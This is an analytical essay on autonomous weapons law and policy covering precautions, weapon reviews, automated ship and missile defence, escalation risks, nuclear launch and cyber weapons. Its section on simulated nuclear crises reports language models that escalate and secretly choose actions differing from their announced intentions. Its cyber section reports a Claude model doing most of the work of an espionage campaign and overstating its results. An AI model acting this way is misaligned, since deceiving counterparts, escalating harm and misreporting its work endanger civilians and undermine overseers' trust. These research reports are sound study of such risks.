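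The ICRC and Jensen would probably both object to the crew's munition. The ICRC would say that the crew cannot foresee the strikes well enough. Jensen requires autonomous weapons to be able to cancel an attack based on evidence either sent to them or gathered by their own sensors, and this munition cannot.

Jensen and the ICRC would disagree about a munition that could recognise buses, estimate the blast and hold off whenever people were too close, and that had proved more reliable than a human crew in trials. Jensen would accept it if it also assessed military advantage properly. The ICRC says that technical features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions, so the crew would still need limits and, where feasible, a way to intervene. The ICRC's position is safer for civilians while such trials do not exist. If they did exist, insisting on human judgement for its own sake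 would need a moral argument, because the text of Article 57 does not clearly provide a legal one.

Boulanin and colleagues found the same division among experts at a 2019 workshop in Stockholm. Some thought technology was the only limit on autonomy, while others thought the law required human value judgements however good the technology became. Both groups still expected users to control the weapon's settings, its surroundings and the means of supervising it.

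States have not settled the matter either. A December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to comply with the law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair had moved that idea from the draft's part on existing law to its part on obligations specific to these weapons. This made it easier for states to accept the idea without conceding that the law already required it.

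In March 2026, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment", which no longer attaches "human" to "control". Greece's delegate told the United Nations meeting that Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record at the same session, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that these words create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. The experts' consensus therefore leaves the legal dispute open.

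### Weapon reviews

Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state is supposed to do this long before any crew receives the weapon.

Reviewers first check whether the weapon is specifically banned, as chemical weapons and blinding lasers are, or causes unnecessary suffering. They then ask whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects under normal conditions of use. For the munition in the example, reviewers would need to know how often it mistakes buses for troop carriers, in what weather, and what happens if the enemy tries to deceive its sensors. They might approve it for open country and forbid flights of more than 45 minutes near civilian roads. They cannot judge the attack at 14:00 because they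 know nothing about the bridge or the convoy.

The treaty obligation binds only the Protocol's parties, which do not include the United States, Israel, India or Turkey. The United States reviews weapons under its own regulations. Turkey told the Geneva meeting that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The ICRC considers reviews essential for every state. Jensen describes a general legal duty to ensure that weapons comply with the law, but concedes that states do not always observe the review requirement. In the 2010s, researchers counted about twenty or fewer states known to have a regular review procedure. Others may review weapons in secret, because the Protocol does not require a state to disclose its findings to anyone.

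Software makes legal review harder because it changes after approval. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, summarises work by SIPRI researchers that places legal reviews in the procurement phase. That timing suits a shell, which stays much the same for decades. Suppose, though, that a software update raises the share of camouflaged troop carriers that the munition detects from 90 to 95 per cent, but also raises the rate at which it mistakes a civilian lorry for a carrier from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. On a road with 400 lorries, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.4 to 2. The manufacturer could truthfully call the update an improvement, but the original review would no longer accurately describe the weapon.

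The ICRC says that states must conduct a new review when a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. Jensen also calls for follow-up reviews of weapons that "learn". A full legal review of every update would be slow, and in a war like Ukraine's, engineers may need to change software within days. A ministry could run every new version through a fixed set of tests and send the weapon back for full legal review if its errors exceed a stated limit. The enemy's behaviour changes too, so the ministry would need to add new cases from the battlefield regularly. Reviewers could start with UNIDIR's published scenarios for attacks by air, land and sea, which include legal questions.

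A weapon that keeps learning during its mission is more troublesome because nobody has tested the version that strikes. The ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, partly because a commander would have only probabilities to go on. That reason would also apply to artillery, since gunners have only probabilities about where a shell will land. A better reason is that nobody has measured the errors of software that changed itself during the mission, whereas gunners have measured the scatter of their shells. Turning off learning before launch would avoid the problem with little downside.

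### Responsibility after the strike

Suppose the crew ignores the warning, the munition hits a bus at 15:10 and twelve civilians die. When philosophers write about a "responsibility gap", they are asking who deserves blame for such deaths. The law has separate tests for whether the operator, the commander and the state are legally responsible.

Most war crimes require intent. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers intentionally directing an attack at civilians, and launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The operator wanted to destroy a troop carrier and thought the buses would probably not come. That is careless, perhaps reckless, but it is unlikely to meet either test. Prosecutors might do better under the First Protocol, which makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", because the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted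 that word to include recklessness. Negligence would still not be enough.

Jensen argues that a broad reading of "those who plan or decide" "leaves no accountability gap". This is too optimistic, because the broad reading shows that many people had legal duties, but a person can breach a duty without committing a crime. Jensen makes a better point by drawing on the law professor Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative accountability. An army can investigate a strike, discipline the operator and change its procedures without proving criminal intent, though the weakness of this approach is that the army is investigating itself.

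Commanders are criminally responsible if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly. A munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, and if the operator committed none either, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Prosecutors would have to rely on what the commander personally ordered and knew. That becomes easier after the first mistake, because a commander who reads the report on the bus and releases another munition the next day, with the same settings and another convoy due, would struggle to claim ignorance of the risk.

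Under the First Protocol, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Because nobody has to prove what the operator intended, the state is responsible in many cases where a criminal trial would fail, including those where twenty people each made a small mistake.

The state is still responsible only if there was a violation. If the crew had received no warning and had taken every feasible precaution, the twelve deaths might be a lawful accident, and the state would owe the families nothing, though it could choose to pay. Even when there is a violation, the families may have nowhere to take their claim. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts often refuse to judge combat decisions or the acts of foreign governments.

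Proof is another obstacle, because the attacking state holds the launch settings, the software version and any sensor recordings. According to the ICRC, the draft that delegates considered in Geneva in August 2026 would require weapons to be traceable and explainable. This requirement could matter more to the families on the bus than a new rule about blame. If the launch record shows a two-hour flight time and a convoy warning received before 14:00, investigators can establish who knew about the buses and who could have chosen 45 minutes instead.

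## Automated defence and decisions made in advance

Even critics of autonomous weapons tolerate automated defence, mainly because a ship's crew under missile attack can't choose when the attack begins, as a crew releasing a loitering munition over a road can. The ICRC, for example, would regulate ship-defence guns rather than ban them. These guns mostly shoot at objects with nobody aboard. They fire for a few seconds, close to a ship whose crew is watching, and the crew may die if the guns don't fire.

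### How much time a crew has

Anti-ship missiles fly low so that the curve of the Earth hides them for as long as possible. A radar h₁ metres above the sea, however powerful, can detect a missile flying at h₂ metres only within about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. With the radar at 16 metres and the missile at 4, the limit is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or roughly 25 kilometres.

A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 25 kilometres in 83 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres a second covers the same distance in 28 seconds.

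The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because the interceptor also needs time to reach the missile. Suppose the ship needs to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second. The crew then has about 61 seconds to decide about the slower missile and 17 about the faster one. If twelve missiles arrive together and an officer needs ten seconds to decide about each, the officer would finish only six in time if they are the slower type, or one if they are the faster type. A last-ditch gun such as Phalanx, which reaches about 1.5 kilometres, has the slower missile in range for five seconds and the faster one for less than two.

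This does not prove that the machine must always fire by itself. An officer who sees twelve missiles coming from one direction at one speed could approve an attack on all of them in one ten-second decision and let the software assign the interceptors. In the Directive's terms, the officer would have selected a specific target group. The case for full automation is strongest against fast missiles and for last-ditch guns, and much weaker against slow targets that the crew can see from far away.

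### Who does what in each mode

The table compares Phalanx with three larger systems. The Aegis combat system links the radars and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers and some allied warships. Patriot is a land-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and Iron Dome is Israel's defence against short-range rockets. Their owners keep the exact settings secret, but public descriptions agree on the general outline of how they work, except that accounts of the operator's role in Iron Dome vary.

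| System | Mode | What the machine does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Manual | Searches, tracks, evaluates the threat and recommends firing | Gives the order to fire |
| Phalanx | Automatic | Does all of this and fires | Watches, and can hold fire |
| Phalanx | Surface | Keeps the gun on a boat or helicopter | Picks the target on a thermal camera and fires |
| Aegis | Manual | Tracks aircraft and missiles | Directs each engagement |
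| Aegis | Semi-automatic and "Auto SM" | Carries out more of the preparation | Must still act before a missile leaves the ship |
| Aegis | "Auto Special" | Fires at anything that meets preset criteria | Watches, and can stop it |
| Patriot | Semi-automatic | Classifies targets and ranks them by urgency | Orders each engagement |
| Patriot | Automatic | Fires at whatever it classifies as a threat | Watches, and can veto |
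| Iron Dome | Usual operation | Predicts where each rocket will land and proposes interceptions | Confirms the launch |
| Iron Dome | Automatic, reportedly for heavy salvoes | Launches the interceptors too | Watches |

A captain might keep Aegis in a manual mode in peacetime, because almost every aircraft on the screen is harmless, and switch to Auto Special only when a mass missile attack seems imminent.

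Automatic modes also differ in what they check. Phalanx measures an aircraft's speed and course but does not check its identity. In February 1991 an American frigate's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of radar decoys that the battleship *Missouri* had launched. The gun could not detect that a friendly ship lay behind the decoys, and four rounds hit the battleship but killed no one.

### Moving the judgement forward

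Pre-authorisation is a human decision, made in advance, to let a system act by itself when stated conditions are met. The person chooses the mode, the zone and the criteria rather than judging each shot.

A captain sailing through a strait that airliners cross might set the ship's defence system to fire automatically at anything within 15 kilometres that flies below 100 metres, moves faster than 250 metres a second and is heading for the ship. The system would ignore a cruising airliner, which may be fast enough but flies at about 10,000 metres. An allied jet returning low and fast towards the ship would meet every condition, so the captain has to keep allied jets out of that airspace or add a condition that the target has failed to answer an electronic request to identify itself.

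These settings go out of date. If the captain chose them at dawn and an allied carrier starts recovering aircraft nearby at noon, the software will keep using the same settings even though they have become reckless. A pre-authorisation should expire after a few hours unless an officer renews it, and someone should be assigned to watch for events that ought to cancel it.

Pre-authorisation works fairly well at sea because the captain can list nearly everything that might meet the criteria. The crew that sent a munition along a road for two hours also decided in advance, but it could not list what might appear on it.

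Iron Dome shows that criteria set in advance can also determine who is left unprotected. Its software calculates where a rocket will land and, to save expensive interceptors, does not intercept those heading for areas that people have mapped as open ground. In July 2014 a rocket killed a man in a Negev Bedouin village that the Israeli state did not recognise, and civil rights groups said that the defences treated such villages as empty land. If they were right, the decision not to protect the village was made when the map was drawn, long before the launch, and an operator would have seen the system working normally.

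### The American exemption

The US Department of Defense gives some defensive weapons a shorter route to approval. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An operator-supervised weapon is exempt from this review if it engages only "materiel", for local defence against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". It must protect either an installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard. A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a decision, like the missile that arrives in 28 seconds. A saturation attack involves too many weapons at once, like the twelve that need 120 seconds.

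The exemption covers only the senior review. An exempt weapon must still pass tests and a legal review, and commanders may not modify it or use it outside the exemption without first getting approval.

Two parts of the text are looser than the arithmetic justifies. "Materiel" means equipment, and the Directive does not make clear whether a piloted aircraft counts. The 2012 version instead excluded "selecting humans as targets", which at least referred to people explicitly. A separate exemption, for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. A supervised gun defending an uncrewed boat against materiel targets could therefore skip the senior review even without the usual justification for automation, for example if its operator had ten minutes to decide and no American life was at risk.

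### Where defence turns into attack

"Local defence" is easy to recognise on a ship in the open ocean, but harder when the defended object moves towards the enemy. A ship that automatically engages threats within 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres. If it sails 100 kilometres along a hostile coast, its zone passes over about 2,300 square kilometres, which may include fishing boats, coastal roads and an airport. Although the crew has only defended itself, it has carried an automatic weapon into places where other people live. The captain would need to review the settings for each stretch of coast, and perhaps turn off automatic fire near the airport.

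As the zone grows, more can go wrong and there is less reason to leave the decision to a machine. The Directive allows a networked defence in which the weapon stands far from the base it protects. Widening a zone's radius from 5 to 50 kilometres multiplies its area by 100, from about 79 to 7,850 square kilometres, and with it the number of harmless things that might match the criteria. It also gives the defenders more time, since a missile travelling at 300 metres a second takes 167 seconds to cross 50 kilometres.

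The Directive's verb "intercept" helps to define the limit of automated defence. It covers shooting down a rocket but not automatically firing back at the truck that launched it, even if the truck is reloading, because the truck has a crew and may be parked beside a block of flats.

Counter-drone weapons are the hardest of these cases because they protect places where civilians live. A small drone that flies at 20 metres a second and comes into view 2 kilometres away leaves the defenders 100 seconds. That is enough time for someone to look at the picture and ask whether the drone belongs to a television crew, so a single drone is hardly a time-critical attack. Forty arriving together would take 400 seconds to check at ten seconds each, and would be a saturation attack by any reasonable definition. If a gun fires over a town, its bullets can land there, and any drone it hits will fall on the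 town with whatever it was carrying. Jamming avoids the danger from bullets but not from the falling drone. The defenders could settle much of this in advance by letting the system jam automatically, forbidding the gun to fire below a certain angle, and reserving automatic gunfire for large groups of drones.

American orders issued in autumn 2026 put pressure on officials to approve counter-drone weapons quickly. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 28 September in which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. He also sought faster safety reviews and radio-frequency permissions, and a single process to cut software approvals from months to days or weeks for systems that had already passed tests. According to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled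 counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), a revised version issued on 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Completed legal reviews go to the department's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser.

Unidentified drones had been flying over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms, so Hegseth had a real problem to solve. Neither of Vincent's articles mentions new permission for weapons to fire by themselves, so the Directive's conditions presumably still apply. But an official who refuses a request now has to explain the refusal to the body that wants the weapons. Vincent mentions no matching duty to record the risks of acting, such as hitting a medical helicopter. The memorandum would be better if it required this too, because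 officials respond to what they have to write down.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

In the British case, Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, because they covered such missiles from all over the world rather than just the ones Iraq might have had. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked its headquarters' wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to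 decide, and their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. They fired in what they believed was self-defence.

A person ordered that launch. Automatic mode played a larger part in the American pilot's death. According to published accounts, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because several radars were interfering with one another. A commander ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, apparently as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The order had removed the crew's safeguard, which was keeping the launcher inactive.

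The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach can suit a heavy missile attack when few friendly aircraft are flying, but Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each missile engaged. Two of those sorties ended in wrongful shootdowns, an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. That rate would be excellent in a test, but with so many friendly aircraft in the sky, it still meant the deaths of three airmen. The board recommended more operator involvement, and the ratio of friendly flights to missiles supports that advice.

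### The *Vincennes*

The *Vincennes* case complicates any simple demand for more human involvement. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people aboard the airliner.

The crew made the decision. Aegis showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a military code, probably picked up from an aircraft on the ground, and told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The navy's investigation found that the system had worked as designed. It blamed stress, fixation on the task and the crew's unconscious distortion of data to fit the attack they expected.

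A later reconstruction suggests that Aegis also contributed to the error by giving the airliner a new track number and reassigning the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data on the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

The pre-authorisation described earlier covered only low and very fast objects, so it would not have permitted firing on the airliner, which was about 4,000 metres up and flying at roughly 195 metres a second. Narrow criteria chosen calmly in advance can protect civilians better than a frightened crew. But in Kuwait the criteria were too broad and the crew accepted the result. Commanders therefore have to compare the specific criteria with the specific crew, and consider how many non-hostile aircraft are nearby.

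### How automated responses could widen a conflict

All these accidents involved one side's weapons. In a confrontation between two automated forces, each side's response could trigger the other's.

In a hypothetical case, two rival navies have programmed their weapons in advance. The first navy's ships will shoot down any drone within 5 kilometres, and its missiles will attack whatever fires on those ships. The second navy's uncrewed boats will fire on any ship that destroys one of its drones. A gust blows one of the second navy's surveillance drones across the 5-kilometre line, and five seconds later a ship's gun destroys it. After 20 seconds the uncrewed boats are firing at the ship. After 50, the ship's missiles hit the boats and the tender that controls them, killing the forty sailors aboard. Each rule looked reasonable to the admiral who approved it. The two presidents hear about the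 drone and the deaths ten minutes later.

Writers call this a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down about 9 per cent and most of the way back up within roughly half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel sales, but no equivalent body can halt fighting between two navies or undo the damage.

In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the analyst Burgess Laird describes four ways in which such weapons could make a crisis between the United States and Russia worse:

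- Fear of a sudden attack at machine speed could push a state to strike first.
- Fighting could outrun political decisions, leaving leaders no time to exchange messages or consider a way out.
- Russia could mistake a conventional campaign for an attempt to disarm its nuclear forces, for instance if NATO swarms attacked air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad that both kinds of forces rely on.
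- Weapons programmed to exploit every opening could treat an enemy's pause as an opportunity when it was meant as an offer to talk.

Laird's third danger depends on what the swarms attack and would also exist with piloted aircraft. The other three depend more directly on speed or on the absence of people. Altmann and Sauer (2017) reach a similar conclusion from Cold War history in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, and they also expect an arms race.

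There is little evidence, because no two forces with autonomous systems have fought each other in a crisis between great powers. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it, and all sides had autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Yuna Wong, the lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. She said "it was a different game" once the simulated fighting began to kill people.

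The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. Pre-authorisation then becomes a threat, because a state that switches its defences to automatic signals to its enemy that nobody will be there to hesitate. Signalling this way is dangerous because it also makes an accident more likely. One exploratory game cannot show how often this would happen, and the game depended on people's ideas of how future machines would behave.

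The imaginary naval clash suggests automating interception but leaving return fire to people. The first response destroyed a drone, and the fighting spread because the other two rules required return fire against ships and boats. If both navies had automated only interception, the incident would have ended with one drone lost and a complaint by telephone. Good defences can also slow a crisis, since a leader who expects to survive the first salvo has less reason to answer it at once. A state can adopt some rules of this kind on its own. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, whose expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships even if China rejected or broke them.

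### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

RAND had to use people to imagine what machines would do. Researchers can now have language models play the leaders, which tests the advice a decision-support system might give during a crisis rather than the behaviour of an automated weapon such as a ship's gun.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that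 had the accident knew it was one.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 made an extreme choice that the accident rule raised to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

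GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look far more cautious than it was.

The rules of the game partly explain this. The side that escalated further on a given turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so using a nuclear weapon was often a good move. The leaders in Payne's game also had Cold War personalities, one of them with a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios told the model that its opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the effects of deadline and scenario are hard to separate.

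League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result in a few runs of their own. They let the models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. Two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute twice found a way to avoid war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson ordered one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Other analysts blame escalation on training data full of Cold War strategy. League and Dawson admit that their runs cannot settle the question, and they propose a few hundred more with a single model, changing one feature at a time. Repeating the same game measures a model's bias precisely but does not show where the bias comes from.

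In a much larger test of single decisions, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models gave 380,560 answers to many variations of 151 written scenarios. (The lead author, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, is not the law professor who wrote about precautions.) In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, though the share that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 per cent.

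Part of the gap between Payne's 95 per cent and this 2 per cent arises because the first is a share of games and the second is a share of answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, and so about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the rules, the opponents and the models.

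The benchmark's more useful finding for military staffs is that the models' advice was inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Such inconsistency would be unacceptable in a human adviser. Like Payne's game, the benchmark used artificial scenarios, and it had no human answers for comparison. Neither study shows what a real leader would do after reading a model's advice.

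### Nuclear launch

Governments agree more widely about nuclear launch than about any other decision a machine might make. One reason is that a leader has little time to decide, but far more than a Phalanx crew. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps ten minutes. More importantly, launching in return does not stop the incoming missiles. A country with submarines at sea can retaliate the next day, and a mistaken launch could kill millions of people.

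In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket launches. Software programmed to launch whenever the satellites reported missiles would have launched.

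The Soviet Union nevertheless built a partly automated system for retaliation, called Perimeter and known in the West as the "Dead Hand", which entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and designers. By their accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the system could not reach the General Staff, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had considered leaving out the officers, but the leadership kept them. Russia's missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

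Perimeter is pre-authorisation on the largest scale. Its defenders say it made the world safer because a leader who was unsure about a warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if the sensors are right and the officers can still refuse. An automatic system might also deter better if enemies knew about it. Payne cites experiments in which Schwartz and Horowitz found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. Soviet leaders gave up most of that advantage by keeping Perimeter secret.

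At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said something similar, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces, though this could mean that officers have orders to launch the strike rather than that a computer would launch it.

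The 2024 statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It does not define human control or provide a way to verify compliance. Neither government appears to have withdrawn it, and their leaders have since discussed AI more broadly, including at a September summit covered in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, after they met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

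In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient. A president who makes the final decision alone may still depend on software for the warning, the damage estimate and the list of possible responses. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to commit formally to effective human control, report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, allow independent audits, and discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Reports and audits would be hard to negotiate because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, whereas agreeing on a shared definition of effective human control would reveal much less.

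That definition would have to treat pre-authorisation differently in different settings. Taken literally, Bessent's description would rule out leaving a warship's gun in automatic mode, unless a captain who chooses the mode counts as being involved. That choice should count for a gun that shoots at missiles, but not for nuclear weapons, because a president who switched on an automatic launcher in the morning would have made a human decision but would not get to judge whether that afternoon's warning was real.

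## Autonomous cyber weapons

Software that automatically responds to an attack can reach a computer on another continent as quickly as one in the next room, whereas a warship's automatic gun can hit only what comes close to the ship. The people who switched the software on may not know whose computer it reaches.

Autonomous cyber capabilities run without real-time human control. Haataja (2024) points out in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a study for the Australian Army, that people control such software beforehand by setting its goal and limits. The software need not use AI; a program that follows a fixed list of instructions qualifies if nobody directs it while it runs.

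### Four kinds of autonomy in networks

The category covers both an office firewall and a program that wrecks computers around the world. For governance, the category matters less than where the software acts and how much people decided before it started.

| Kind | What people decide beforehand | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic defence inside one's own network | Which traffic to block and which faults to repair | Firewalls | A mistake mostly harms the owner, so there is little for other states to object to |
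| Automatic action in someone else's network | What counts as an attack and how strongly to respond | MonsterMind, as alleged | The response may hit the wrong party |
| Self-spreading code | What the target looks like and when copying should stop | Stuxnet, NotPetya | Copies reach computers that nobody considered |
| An AI agent that plans an operation | The goal, and perhaps approval of a few steps | The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 | Nobody has chosen most of the individual actions |

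One program can belong to several categories if it both defends and attacks. Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, repaired flaws in its own software and exploited flaws in its rivals' software, with no human help. The attacks were harmless inside the contest. On the open internet they could have caused an international incident, although the repairs would have been ordinary maintenance.

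### From Stuxnet to an AI agent

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's computers were not connected to the internet, so nobody could steer the program once it was inside. Its designers had made most of the important decisions in advance. They programmed it to do damage only where it found the equipment and settings used at Natanz, and to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges while the control room's screens showed normal readings. It also spread to computers in other countries, but did no physical damage there.

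NotPetya had no comparable restraint. It began in Ukraine and spread worldwide, causing damage that a former White House official later put at about $10 billion. Western governments blamed Russia's military, which Russia denies. If they were right, Russia had little control over the weapon, which also infected its state oil company, Rosneft.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 UNIDIR paper by Vignard, describes MonsterMind, an alleged US National Security Agency (NSA) system for recognising and blocking foreign cyberattacks. The allegation came from Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked the agency's secrets. There were indications that the system might also strike back automatically at the source of an attack. Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and that the Americans might then hit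 a Russian hospital. No public evidence confirms that the programme was ever able to strike back automatically.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to go from examining a network to breaking into it, and which data to take. The model also overstated its results and sometimes presented public information as secret.

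This campaign had a person in the loop, but each approval covered a long series of actions that the person had not seen. Article 36's worry about commanders who stretch the meaning of a single attack applies here too. The supplier, Anthropic, finally stopped the campaign. Over about ten days, while it was still investigating, it closed accounts as it identified them and warned the organisations affected. It published little of the evidence outsiders would need to check who was responsible.

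### Where rules for physical weapons fit badly

Definitions of autonomous weapons are based on selecting a target and applying force to it. A cyber weapon may only delete files, falsify a measurement or freeze a computer for an hour, and the owner can often restore everything from a backup. This does not by itself justify lighter rules for cyber weapons, because the people who depend on the computer may suffer lasting harm even if it is restored. Undark's *Forget Killer Robots* describes the WannaCry program of 2017, which spread by itself, locked computers in British hospitals and forced some of them to turn patients away or divert ambulances.

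A cyber weapon's target is also harder to define. A loitering munition might look for a vehicle of a certain shape, which is one object in one place. A cyber weapon usually looks for a software configuration, which an army and a dental practice may both use. A single server may hold both a military supply database and a school's website. But a cyber weapon's target profile can also be narrower than any missile's. In 2018, IBM researchers demonstrated DeepLocker, a program that could stay inactive until it recognised a specific trigger, such as a particular person's face.

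A commander can confine a munition to a geographic area, but computer networks do not follow geographic boundaries, and a cloud company may move a customer's data to another country overnight. Time limits are also less effective for self-spreading programs. Suppose that such a program starts on one computer and the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes. There would be 4,096 infected machines after two hours and nearly 17 million after four, if that many vulnerable machines existed. Doubling the flight time of a loitering munition would increase its effect far less. For a self-spreading program, a limit on the number of copies is therefore more useful than a limit on hours.

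Unlike a missile, code survives its use, so other people can study and reuse it. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on a hacking tool that the NSA had reportedly developed and then lost control of. Even a careful legal review of that tool would have covered only how Americans meant to use it.

A ship's crew can shoot down a missile without knowing who fired it, but a cyber system that counter-attacks needs to identify the attacker. It usually detects only the last computer in a chain, which the attackers may have taken over from somebody else.

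### The American exclusion

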